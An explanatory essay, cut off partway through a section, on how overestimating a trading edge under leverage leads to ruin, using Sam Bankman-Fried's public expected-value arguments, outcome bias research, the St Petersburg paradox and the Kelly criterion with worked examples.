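# How overestimating a trading edge leads leveraged traders to ruinous bets

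## Edge, leverage and expected value

A leveraged trader bets with borrowed money as well as their own, which multiplies gains and losses by the same factor. How much they borrow depends heavily on their estimate of the edge, which is the bet's average profit. A trader who overestimates the edge will tend to borrow too much, and can then go bust on a trade that would have made money at a smaller size.

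In a well-known recent case, Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm founded in 2017, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in 2019. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 because it could not meet its customers' withdrawals, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. Parker recounts these events in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), the appeals court opinion that upheld the conviction.

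### A trader with $100 million

Suppose a trader has $100 million, borrows another $300 million, and puts all $400 million into a single asset. The trader's equity is the value of the asset minus the debt, or $100 million. Leverage is the size of the position divided by the equity, which here is 4.

The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, published in May 2026, uses the same ratio of total assets to equity for securities dealers. For hedge funds, it also gives a wider measure that includes derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. A fund can use derivatives to build a very large position without borrowing the full amount, so counting only its loans would miss much of its risk. On the wider measure, hedge fund leverage in the third quarter of 2025 was close to its highest level since the data began in 2013.

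Back to the trader. On average the asset returns 8% a year more than the loan costs. That 8% is the edge: the average profit on the bet beyond what the same money would earn without risk. (The example treats the borrowing rate as the riskless rate. All the figures below are net of it, as though the loan were free.)

The asset rarely returns exactly 8%. Its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly returns, is 20%. If the returns follow a bell curve, about two years in three fall within 20 percentage points of the average, between a loss of 12% and a gain of 28%. In about one year in six, the asset loses more than 12%.

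Expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A crude version of the example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Let there be only two kinds of year, equally likely: a good one in which the asset gains 28%, and a bad one in which it loses 12%. The average is still 8% and the standard deviation is still 20%. On a $400 million position the good year brings in $112 million and the bad year costs $48 million, so the expected gain is

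0.5 × $112 million − 0.5 × $48 million = $32 million.

The expected profit is 8% of $400 million, or $32 million. That is a 32% return on the trader's own $100 million, four times the expected return without borrowing.

Leverage also magnifies the loss in the bad year. The trader loses 48% of their equity, four times the 12% an unleveraged trader would have lost. Such a year is not unusual, as it is only one standard deviation below average. The asset is now worth $352 million and the debt is still $300 million, so the equity is down to $52 million. Leverage has risen from 4 to almost 7 without the trader buying anything, which leaves them more vulnerable to further losses. At about this stage, lenders start to demand more collateral (a margin call).

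If the asset falls by 25%, the trader loses all their equity. This is ruin, a loss so large that the trader cannot go on betting. A 25% fall is 33 percentage points below the average return, or 1.65 standard deviations. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of ending the year with a fall at least that large is about 5%. The true risk of ruin is probably higher, because large falls are more common in real markets than under a bell curve. The 5% also excludes years in which the price falls by more than 25% but recovers by December, and lenders may close the trader's position before the recovery.

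### The same trade with a believed edge of 16%

If the trader comes to believe that the edge is 16%, the calculated expected gain doubles to $64 million. The trader still owns the same asset and owes the same debt, and the new belief has no effect on next year's price.

A trader can arrive at this estimate by misjudging one probability by 20 points, even with the size of each gain and loss exactly right. In the two-outcome version, a trader who puts the chance of a good year at 70%, when it is really 50%, calculates an expected value of 0.7 × $112 million − 0.3 × $48 million = $64 million.

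Overestimating an edge does harm only when the trader enlarges the position because of it, for instance by borrowing $700 million instead of $300 million and holding $800 million of the asset. The table shows the trade from the original position to the enlarged one, with the chance of ruin calculated from the bell curve.

| | $400m position, true edge of 8% | $400m position, believed edge of 16% | $800m position, believed edge of 16% | $800m position, true edge of 8% |
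|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $32m | $64m | $128m | $64m |
| Result one standard deviation below average | −$48m | −$16m | −$32m | −$96m |
| Fall in the asset that wipes out the equity | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Chance of ending the year below that line | 5% | 2% | 8% | 15% |

With $800 million at stake, the trader thinks an ordinary bad year would cost about a third of the firm, when it would actually cost 96%. The trader also puts the chance of ruin at about half its true value. The same overestimate that made a larger position look attractive also made it look safer than it is.

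Even at the true edge, the $800 million position has an expected gain of $64 million (last column), twice that of the smaller one. Correcting the overestimate would not, by itself, give a trader who cares only about expected value a reason to cut the position.

### Where such a calculation can fail

That awkwardness comes from maximising expected profit. As long as the edge is above zero, expected profit grows in proportion to the position, so a trader who maximises it should borrow as much as anyone will lend. Such a trader is risk-neutral and values a sure $1 million and an even chance of $2 million equally. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda after Bankman-Fried, testified at his trial that he thought about bets in roughly this way. Michigan Public (2023) reported her recollection that he had talked of being willing to lose $10 million on a coin flip, provided that he stood to win more than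 $10 million. That bet has a positive expected value and is harmless for somebody with $1 billion, but somebody with exactly $10 million has an even chance of having nothing left to bet with. The expected value is the same in both cases because the formula doesn't include the bettor's wealth. Other targets do include it, such as the long-run growth rate that the Kelly stake maximises.

The probabilities can be wrong too, and expected value can be extremely sensitive to them. A 2023 review in the London Review of Books explains expected value as the likelihood of something happening multiplied by its impact, and gives an extreme example. A donor could spend $25,000 on a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity. The reviewer assumes that ordinary charity can save a life for $5,000. Valuing 7 billion lives at that price makes the project worth $35,000, more than the donor would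 spend. But if the true chance is one in two billion, the project is worth $17,500 and the donor should keep the money for something else. No one could distinguish those two probabilities using a record of past events. A trader has more evidence than the donor, since markets produce prices every day, but an edge of 8% is still hard to distinguish from one of 16% when volatility is 20%.

Traders can also overestimate a bet's expected value by leaving out other people's losses. If the asset falls by 40%, the $400 million position loses $160 million. The trader's equity covers the first $100 million and the lenders lose the other $60 million. A trader who counts only their own $100 million understates the worst outcomes, and the more they borrow, the larger the share of those losses that others bear. The same review gives a hypothetical bet, not one Bankman-Fried described, in which he has an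 even chance of making $100 billion to give away or of losing everything and going to prison. It puts the expected value at $50 billion, which counts the losing outcome as zero. At FTX, the sentencing judge put other people's losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Neumeister reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

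### Bad bets and bad outcomes

Suppose the trader with the $400 million position has the bad year and loses $48 million. The loss alone is little evidence that the bet was a mistake, because the trader knew beforehand that such years happen. A bet is bad if it was too large, or not worth making at all, given what the trader knew or could have found out at the time, even if it goes on to make a lot of money.

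People readily accept this distinction but have trouble applying it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 students read descriptions of medical decisions and rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, they rated the successful version 0.70 higher on average, even though they knew the odds and each of them rated both versions. Baron and Hershey found the same tendency in other experiments with gambles for money. The sample of students was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692 online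 participants, found the effect again.

Because nobody knows the true edge of a real trade, you can still learn a little about it from the outcome. Baron and Hershey make the comparison with cards: you learn a little about a deck of unknown make-up by drawing a red card from it, but nothing about an ordinary deck, because you already know what is in it. The students were in the same position as someone drawing from the ordinary deck.

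One year's result is weak evidence of the size of a trader's edge. Suppose an observer thinks the chance of a good year is equally likely to be 50% (an edge of 8%) or 70% (an edge of 16%). A bad year has a 50% chance in the first case and 30% in the second, so after seeing one, the observer should assign a probability of about 63% to the lower edge. After a good year, they should assign about 58% to the higher edge.

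If the asset fell by 60%, it would be much more plausible that the volatility was never 20%, because a fall that large would be 3.4 standard deviations below average and should happen about once in 3,000 years on the trader's own assumptions. Even then, a record of what the trader knew and assumed when choosing the size of the bet is usually better evidence. Such records mostly come to light after a disaster. As Baron and Hershey point out, nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a decision that turned out well, so reckless bets that happen to win tend to escape examination.

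Some of FTX's investments did very well after its collapse, particularly a stake in the AI company Anthropic, and the proceeds helped to repay customers, according to Molly White's newsletter article *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the trial judge should have let the jury hear about the value of his investments. Parker held that later gains were irrelevant to whether he had committed fraud, because the offence was complete once he had taken the money by deception. The ruling did not address the size of his bets, but the later gains are weak evidence on that question too, because a price rise in 2024 does not show that the bet was a sensible size in 2021. Bankman-Fried has since asked the Supreme Court to consider whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in such trials, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review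 His Fraud Conviction*.

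## The argument for maximising expected money

A trader who maximises expected profit should borrow as much as anyone will lend, and most people take that as a reason to maximise something else. Between 2020 and 2022, Bankman-Fried argued in public that maximising expected profit is roughly the right policy for someone who plans to give the money away. His argument is better than its reputation. Its core mathematics is valid, but it makes doubtful assumptions about charity, other donors and the bets that a ruined trader will miss.

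### "Better is Bigger"

On 10 December 2020 Bankman-Fried posted "Better is Bigger", a Twitter thread about how much to stake on a good bet. Constantin quotes much of it and replies in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*. Bankman-Fried's first example is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and pays even money. He wrote that someone with $100,000 might reasonably stake half of it if their happiness rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so that going from $10,000 to $100,000 is worth as much to them as going from $100,000 to $1 million. Half is also the Kelly stake for this coin.

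He then offered a "wackier", one-time bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake and a 90% chance of losing it. The Kelly stake is about $10,000. Bankman-Fried thought that reasonable for many people but said he would "probably do more like $50k", because his own utility function (the value he put on each level of wealth) was "closer to linear". With a linear function, the second million dollars is worth as much as the first.

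His reason was the price of what he wanted to buy. Dealing with tropical diseases, global warming and the risk of nuclear war would cost trillions of dollars, so one person's winnings would be a small addition to a very large total. He put this as maximising the average value of log(W + $1 trillion), where W is the donor's own wealth. As long as W is far below a trillion,

log($1 trillion + W) ≈ log($1 trillion) + W / $1 trillion.

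The first term on the right is a constant and the second is proportional to W, so maximising their sum is almost the same as maximising expected wealth. For a fortune of $1 billion, the approximation is off by about 0.05%. Bankman-Fried still accepted the logarithm for the world's spending as a whole, but pointed out that a small enough piece of a curve looks like a straight line.

The line does start to bend at about the size of fortune he later had. For an even-money bet that wins 51% of the time, the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll, or about $20 billion if the bankroll includes the trillion. A donor with less than $20 billion should stake everything, and a donor with $30 billion should stake about two thirds of it.

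The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that other people will spend $1 trillion on the causes the donor cares about. If they will spend only $20 billion, a donor with $10 billion should stake 2% of the combined $30 billion, or $600 million, on the same coin. That is 6% of the donor's own money, rather than all of it.

The $50,000 stake doesn't follow from the formula. On the 10,000-fold bet, each extra dollar staked adds about $1,000 to the average outcome, so someone maximising log(W + $1 trillion) should stake all $100,000. Staking only half would make sense for someone who values an extra dollar about 41% less each time their wealth doubles. That figure is 50% for the logarithm and zero for a linear function. The $50,000 was an offhand number in a Twitter thread, but it fits the logarithm, which is the ordinary cautious assumption, much better than the linear function he professed.

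### The donor's case

He made the argument at greater length in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. 80,000 Hours (2022) recorded the interview in February 2022 and released it in April. Bankman-Fried said that doing good has no decreasing returns and that "more good is more good". A donor might eventually run out of good uses for money, but he noted that mitigating a single tropical disease can cost $1 billion a year, and guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before then.

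In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin then described someone gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. Wiblin said this would be "madness" for a person spending the money on themselves but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried replied, "Completely agree."

Bankman-Fried's argument needed two separate claims. The first is that twice as much money does about twice as much good, and the second is that a donor should rank gambles by the average amount of good they do. Most of his critics have disputed the first. But a person can accept it and still reject the second, preferring a smaller amount of good for certain over a gamble with a slightly higher average. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving* notes that philosophers usually assume the best gamble is the one with the highest expected utility, and that recent work has challenged this assumption.

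His main practical example was founding FTX. He told Wiblin that he was the most optimistic person at the company and gave the exchange a 20% chance of being at all successful. The largest exchanges were making a few billion dollars a year, and a fifth of that is roughly $400 million. He reduced this to perhaps $100 million a year because success would not necessarily make FTX the biggest, and he valued the whole venture at something like $1 billion.

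Constantin objects that almost anybody would take this bet, and that seems right. Alameda already existed and could keep trading if the exchange failed, so the founders were risking some money and a lot of their time. A cautious person would accept a 20% chance of an enormous gain if failure wouldn't ruin them. You would need to see a trader risk ruin to tell whether they were risk-neutral or merely ambitious.

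### Staking everything, every time

The mathematics is short. Take a coin that pays even money and wins with probability *p*, and let the trader stake a fraction *f* of their wealth. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so on average one round multiplies it by

*p*(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) = 1 + *f*(2*p* − 1).

If *p* is above one half, 2*p* − 1 is positive, so the average rises steadily with *f*. It is highest when *f* = 1, which means staking everything.

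This remains true over many rounds, even though a trader who goes broke has to sit out the rest. Constantin quotes a proof by Abram Demski, who writes about decision theory, that relies on the average of a product of independent quantities being equal to the product of their averages. After *n* rounds, the trader's average wealth is [1 + *f*(2*p* − 1)]ⁿ times what they started with, which already accounts for the rounds a bankrupt trader misses. Maximising that average means maximising each factor.

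Staking everything for ten rounds on a coin that wins 60% of the time gives an average of 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2, times the starting wealth. Staking half each time gives an average of 2.6 times. But a trader who stakes everything has money at the end only if they win all ten rounds. If they start with $100 million, they have a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing and a 0.6% chance of ending with $102 billion.

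| Chance of winning each round | Stake that maximises expected wealth | Average after ten all-in rounds | Chance of having anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | nothing | 0.82 times the start | 0.08% |
| 51% | everything | 1.22 times | 0.12% |
| 60% | everything | 6.2 times | 0.6% |
| 75% | everything | 58 times | 5.6% |
| 99% | everything | 926 times | 90% |

Demski calls the resulting behaviour crazy. In the 51% row, for example, the trader accepts a 99.88% chance of losing everything in return for a 22% increase in the average.

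A trader who maximises expected money stakes everything on a 51% coin, just as they would on a 99% one, because the stake depends only on whether the edge is positive. They don't have to measure the edge precisely, but a small error about whether it is positive can ruin them. Suppose the trader believes that the coin wins 51% of the time and the true figure is 49%. Even for someone who cares only about expected money, the right decision was to stake nothing and keep the $100 million. Staking everything for ten rounds instead gives them a 0.08% chance of $102 billion and otherwise leaves them with nothing, which is worth $82 million on average. A Kelly bettor who made the same two-point mistake would stake 2% of their wealth each round and lose about 0.4% of it over the ten rounds, on average.

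A trader who wants to maximise expected money does not need special opportunities. Haghani and White (2022) point out in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* that the stock market has a positive expected return over the riskless rate, so such a trader could keep buying call options on it, contracts that pay out only if the price rises above a set level. If the options are fairly priced and that level is well above today's price, this would almost certainly ruin the trader quickly, with a tiny chance of making them the richest person in the world. Haghani and White write that they have never met anybody who makes important financial decisions with close to zero aversion to risk.

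### A 51% chance of doubling the world

Bankman-Fried gave the best-known statement of his view in a January 2022 podcast interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, transcribed in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Cowen asked whether a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried said. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

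Bankman-Fried first asked whether the two Earths could interact. If they could, people from one might eventually have settled the other anyway, so the copy would add less than it seemed to. He also asked how anyone could know that the game worked as described, but set that aside to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen said that repeated play would surely "St. Petersburg paradox" everyone into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it would not necessarily do so: "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

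In the published transcript, Bankman-Fried never explicitly says that he would keep playing, though his replies make little sense unless he accepts the bet. Haghani and White's version of the exchange has him saying "yeah" twice, but neither "yeah" appears in the transcript. At his sentencing in March 2024, Judge Kaplan described him as a man willing to flip a coin over whether life on Earth continued. Cowen (2024) posted that remark next to the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

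The St Petersburg paradox is a puzzle that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. Pearson (2022), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox (AKA How to Not Pull a FTX)*, describes a version in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected winnings are

½ × $1 + ¼ × $2 + ⅛ × $4 + … = $0.50 + $0.50 + $0.50 + …

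which is infinite. Somebody who maximises expected money should hand over everything they have for a ticket, yet Pearson says that people will rarely pay more than $10. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, suggested that people value money roughly by its logarithm. On that assumption a person with $1 million should pay about $11.

The expected value is also finite if the prize is limited. If the house has $1 trillion and hands over all of it after a long enough run of tails, the ticket is worth about $21 to a risk-neutral player. About half of that value comes from runs with a chance of less than one in a million. Payouts in real markets are limited too, so the paradox in its pure form is not much of an objection to a trader who maximises expected money.

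Cowen's game raises a slightly different problem, because each round has a finite and favourable expected value. After ten rounds there are 1.22 Earths on average, and a 1 in 840 chance that any are left. Every further round raises the average, so there is no best time to stop. But a player who always accepts the next bet is certain to lose everything, and never gets to enjoy the enormously valuable existence, because the same rule requires staking it again after every win.

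All-in betting owes its expected value to an unbroken winning streak, which after any finite number of rounds has a small positive probability and a payoff large enough to make up for it. Constantin instead says that scenarios of zero probability still count towards the expected value, but a commenter on the post points out that such scenarios add nothing to an average. Constantin also asks whether you want your decisions to depend almost entirely on outcomes you will almost certainly never see, and that practical question still applies after the correction.

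### Twice the money and twice the good

The donor's case is strongest for charities that can keep doing the same thing with more money. Tomasik (2013) argued that donors to large, highly scalable charities should be roughly risk-neutral, and that for small start-up charities "the exact opposite is true". Constantin accepts that a few thousand dollars spent on mosquito nets fits the scalable case well, but says that gifts of millions or billions are different because they change the organisations that receive them. An organisation's first employee is usually more useful than its hundredth, and FTX's Future Fund gave to many small, new organisations.

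Bankman-Fried partly agreed. He told Cowen that he could see "billions a year" that donors could spend extremely effectively, but that people needed to invent more ways to spend money before effective altruism could absorb the money it was going to have. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and he was one of its largest donors. In early 2022 his foundation aimed to give away more than $100 million that year, about 1% or less of his fortune. He had a fair reply to critics who said that this showed diminishing returns. A donor need not spend everything at once, and people who know that money is coming will look for better uses for it. The returns on $10 billion probably diminish more slowly if it is spent over 20 years than if it is spent within one.

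Returns would have to diminish very slowly for his purposes. Suppose a donor with $10 billion has a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. The bet does more good on average only if the second $10 billion does at least 96% as much good as the first (49 divided by 51), so the donor should turn the bet down if the second $10 billion does 5% less. At a 60% chance of winning, the second $10 billion has to do two thirds as much good, and at 75% only a third. In Wiblin's example the odds are exactly even, so any drop in usefulness makes it a bad bet.

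A donor with a huge edge can therefore be right to take the bet even if they are quite wrong about diminishing returns. If the edge is thin, the bet is worth taking only if twice the money does almost exactly twice the good. A thin edge is also more likely to turn out not to exist. According to 80,000 Hours, Wiblin later published clarifications about diminishing returns and weaknesses in how the episode had handled them. The organisation says it no longer endorses presenting Bankman-Fried as a positive example.

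### Other donors can lose at the same time

Even if the returns to a cause diminish steeply, a donor who provides a tiny part of its funding has another reason to be risk neutral. Their donations hardly affect how much good the next dollar can do, so giving twice as much does about twice the good. The trillion in Bankman-Fried's formula represents everybody else's spending, which stays the same whether he wins or loses.

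Suppose 1,000 donors with $10 million each support the same cause, and each bets everything at even odds on a coin with a 51% chance of winning. If every donor tosses a separate coin, about half of them go broke, but the cause's total funding changes little. It averages $10.2 billion, and 19 times out of 20 it falls between $9.6 billion and $10.8 billion. If they all bet on the same coin, each donor's odds are the same as before, but there is a 49% chance that the cause has nothing.

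Traders' fortunes tend to rise and fall together, as with the shared coin, because most of them depend on the same markets. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that effective altruism had more money than before because of himself and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Bitcoin and the shares of Facebook's parent company, Meta, each lost more than half their value in 2022. A donor who treats other donors' money as fixed misses that a dollar kept safe until the end of that year could do more good than at the start, because so much of the other money had gone.

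In the interview, Wiblin introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (those meant to benefit people in the far future). The reasoning that suits a small donor with $10,000 and an unusual private opportunity does not apply to someone who supplies much of the budget.

### What a ruined trader misses

In the thread, Bankman-Fried conceded that anyone who kept staking much more than $10,000 at a time on the 10,000-fold bet would "probably blow out". A person who started with $100,000 and staked half their money on each attempt would have $98 left after ten losses in a row, which happens 35% of the time. Bankman-Fried's argument for the larger stake assumed a single bet. Pearson allows that this assumption more or less rescues the argument, but finds it strange for someone who said he cared about the long term.

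Demski's proof, which seems to show that the number of bets makes no difference, assumes that every later bet will accept all the money the trader has, so that a trader with ten times the money can make ten times the profit. Suppose instead that a trader with $1 million can bet on a 51% coin today, and that a 90% coin will be available next year with a maximum stake of $1 million. Staking everything today has an expected gain of $20,000. It also carries a 49% chance of missing next year's bet, which is worth $800,000 on average, so the expected cost is $392,000. A trader who cares only about expected money should therefore not bet on today's coin.

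If next year's coin accepted any amount, they should go all in on both. The disagreement is about how much good opportunities grow with the trader's wealth, and many grow very little. For example, Alameda had early success buying bitcoin in one country and selling it at a higher price in another. Such a trade can only grow so large, because buying raises the price in the cheap market and selling lowers it in the expensive one.

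Going broke can also leave a donor's causes worse off than if the donor had never appeared. When FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's entire staff resigned. Going broke has a value of zero in the coin-flip arithmetic, but its value is negative for a charity that has hired people because of a promised grant.

Pearson goes further and calls any stake above Kelly's a mistake, whatever the trader's goals. Pearson argues, following the physicist Ole Peters, that expected value averages over parallel universes, while a person lives through one sequence of bets. Pearson's example is Russian roulette for $1 million a turn. Five out of six people who play once will recommend it, but nobody should play six times. This gives most people a good reason not to maximise expected money, but it does not show that someone who really wants to do so has miscalculated. A donor who cares equally about every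 possible outcome has some reason to want it.

Some evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried also miscalculated. Pearson quotes Matt Hollerbach, an investment writer who had discussed the question with him, as saying that Bankman-Fried thought the all-in bet "maximizes the long term growth rate". If Hollerbach understood him correctly, Bankman-Fried was wrong. All-in betting maximises the average outcome, but almost every trader who does it ends up with the worst possible growth rate, because a single loss permanently takes them to zero.

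### Talk about planets and trades with money

In Bankman-Fried's defence, an answer to a pure hypothetical is weak evidence of how someone trades, because a person can accept an alarming conclusion about a made-up game and still be careful with money. Cowen had fixed the odds by assumption, and Bankman-Fried did ask how anybody could know that the game worked as described before he set the question aside. Earlier in the same interview, he described trading as putting numbers on the world while knowing that you are "forgetting an enormous number of factors".

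The defence is convincing for the planets but less so for the rest of what he said, because the thread was about staking dollars and Wiblin's example was a fortune about the size of the one Bankman-Fried controlled. Bankman-Fried's colleague Ellison apparently took a similar position on a blog. By Pearson's account, she called people who are unwilling to bet this way "lame".

The odds he gave Wiblin for his own giving are harder to fit with either picture. He put the chance that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion at below 10%, though not as low as 1%, and the chance of giving more than $50 billion at about even. Betting everything once on a coin with a 51% chance of winning carries a 49% chance of leaving nothing to give, and doing so twice in a row raises that to 74%. So in February 2022, nine months before FTX went bankrupt, he either was not making the kind of bets he defended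 or believed his odds were far better than 51%.

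## The Kelly rule for long-run growth

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed choosing the stake at which money grows fastest over a long series of bets, instead of the stake that maximises expected money. For the trader with $100 million, Kelly's rule gives a leverage of 2. At a leverage of 4, the trader's wealth has no long-run growth, even though the edge really is 8%.

### The stake for a simple bet

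Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games early enough to bet on them at the old odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything to double their money each time. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, but Kelly thought this "little comfort" to someone who would sooner or later go broke. He looked instead for the fraction of wealth to stake on every bet that would make the gambler's money grow fastest.

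Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor. A gain of 20% followed by a loss of 20% turns $100 into $96, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors.

Suppose a bet wins with probability *p* and loses with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Each dollar staked earns *b* dollars of profit on a win and disappears on a loss. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth, then

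growth per bet = *p* log(1 + *bf*) + *q* log(1 − *f*).

A larger stake raises the first term and lowers the second. At the best stake the two effects cancel, so the slope is zero:

*pb*/(1 + *bf*) − *q*/(1 − *f*) = 0.

Multiplying out gives *pb*(1 − *f*) = *q*(1 + *bf*). Since *p* + *q* = 1, this simplifies to

*f* = *p* − *q*/*b*.

If the Kelly formula gives a negative number, the gambler should not bet. The recommended fraction of wealth to stake is always smaller than *p*, the probability of winning, however large the payout. A bet with a 10% chance of winning therefore never justifies staking more than 10% of the gambler's wealth.

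For an even-money coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the Kelly stake is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of the gambler's money. The growth rate is 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8, or about 2% per toss. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the gambler has 7.5 times the starting money. Staking 40% on the same tosses would leave them with 22% less than at the start. The break-even stake is about 39%. If a gambler keeps staking more than that, their wealth tends to zero, even though every bet is favourable.

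### The growth curve for a leveraged trader

An asset's price moves by small amounts all the time, so the trader needs a continuous version of the formula. For a small return *x*, log(1 + *x*) is approximately *x* − *x*²/2. A trader with leverage *f* earns *f*μ a year on average, where μ is the edge, and the squares of their returns add up to about *f*²σ² a year, where σ is the volatility. So

growth = *f*μ − *f*²σ²/2.

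Doubling the leverage doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Growth is highest at *f* = μ/σ² and falls to zero at twice that. With an edge of 8% and a volatility of 20%, the best leverage is 0.08/0.04 = 2, and growth is zero at 4. The table shows what happens to $100 million over ten years, net of the riskless rate.

| Leverage | Growth rate per year | Median after ten years | Average after ten years | Chance of ever falling to $50m |
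|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | $182m | $223m | 12.5% |
| 2 | 8% | $223m | $495m | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | $182m | $1.1bn | 79% |
| 4 | 0% | $100m | $2.5bn | 100% |
| 8 | −64% | $0.2m | $60bn | 100% |

At a leverage of 4 the trader expects to earn 32% a year, and the volatility term takes away all of it. The median trader still has $100 million after ten years, but will have had a very rough time. At a leverage of 8 the median trader has lost 99.8% of their money. (A growth rate of −64% compounds continuously, and amounts to losing 47% of what is left each year.)

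A trader who follows Kelly's rule but believes an 8% edge is 16% will choose a leverage of 4 instead of 2. Overestimating the edge by a factor of two is therefore enough to remove all the growth.

The edge in this formula must be the ordinary average of yearly returns. Elm Wealth (2017), an investment firm, makes the same point about the Merton rule, a close relative of Kelly's that economists developed separately. Without leverage, money in this asset compounds at only 6% a year. A trader who mistook that 6% for the edge would subtract the effect of volatility twice and choose a leverage of 1.5.

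The formula also assumes that the trader continually resets their leverage. If the price falls by 10%, the $400 million position shrinks to $360 million and the equity to $60 million, so the trader has to sell $120 million of the asset to get back to a leverage of 4. Nobody in the table goes broke, because the formula assumes they can make such sales instantly and at the market price. In the two-outcome version of the example, the asset gains 28% or loses 12% and the trader adjusts once a year. The best leverage is then 2.4, and growth falls to zero at about 4.8. These figures are higher than the formula's because the asset can never lose more than 12% in a year.

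### Half the Kelly stake

Many people who use Kelly's rule stake only half of what it recommends. If a trader takes a fraction *c* of the Kelly leverage, their growth rate is 2*c* − *c*² times the maximum, which is three quarters at *c* = ½. Half Kelly also halves the volatility of the trader's wealth and cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting money from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8.

The curve is symmetrical, so one and a half times Kelly also gives three quarters of the maximum growth. In the running example this is a leverage of 3, which gives the same growth as a leverage of 1 with three times the volatility. A trader who wants growth and dislikes volatility may have good reason to stake less than Kelly but has none to stake more.

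William Ziemba, a finance professor who has used and defended Kelly's rule for decades, describes a simulation in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (2016). A gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Over 1,000 runs, the median gambler ended with $17,269 at full Kelly and $8,043 at half Kelly. Full Kelly turned the $1,000 into more than $100,000 in 166 runs, and half Kelly did so only once. But 84 of the full Kelly gamblers lost at least half their money, compared with 10 at half Kelly, and the unluckiest full Kelly gambler finished with $18. That gambler knew the exact odds and bet the recommended amount every time, and a trader who is unsure of the edge has a further reason to bet less.

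### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly proved that a gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction and stay ahead. He left open whether a gambler could do better by varying the fraction. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), showed that varying it doesn't help in the long run. Any strategy that does not come to resemble Kelly's ends up infinitely far behind it. Breiman also showed that Kelly's rule reaches a distant enough target in the shortest average time.

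These theorems hold however the gambler values money, but they require that he can reinvest his winnings and keep playing indefinitely. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. His winnings add up instead of multiplying, so he should take the bet with the highest expected value each week.

A deadline also changes the best stake. Suppose a gambler has $60, needs $100 and has one toss of the 60% coin left. Under Kelly's rule, the gambler stakes $12 and cannot reach $100 even by winning, while staking $40 gives a 60% chance of reaching it. Breiman worked out how to maximise the chance of reaching a target in a fixed number of tosses, and found that Kelly's rule was a good approximation but not the best strategy.

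The long run can also be longer than a career. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* makes this point about risky businesses and undiversified speculative investments, and it also applies to the running example. After ten years, a trader with the Kelly leverage of 2 has a 74% chance of being ahead of one with a leverage of 4. That chance takes about 68 years to reach 95%. Against a half Kelly trader, reaching 95% takes about 270 years.

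### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson granted that Kelly's rule makes it "virtually certain" that you will end a long series of bets with more money than you would under a different rule. But he showed that the rule can still be the wrong choice for someone whose utility is not logarithmic, however long the series is.

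His counterexample is a family of utility functions in which the value of wealth *W* is *W*^γ/γ. The square root has γ = ½, a linear function has γ = 1, and the logarithm is the limit as γ approaches zero. If each bet multiplies wealth by a random amount *R*, and the gambler always stakes the same fraction, then after *T* independent bets

average utility = (starting wealth)^γ/γ × (average of *R*^γ)^*T*.

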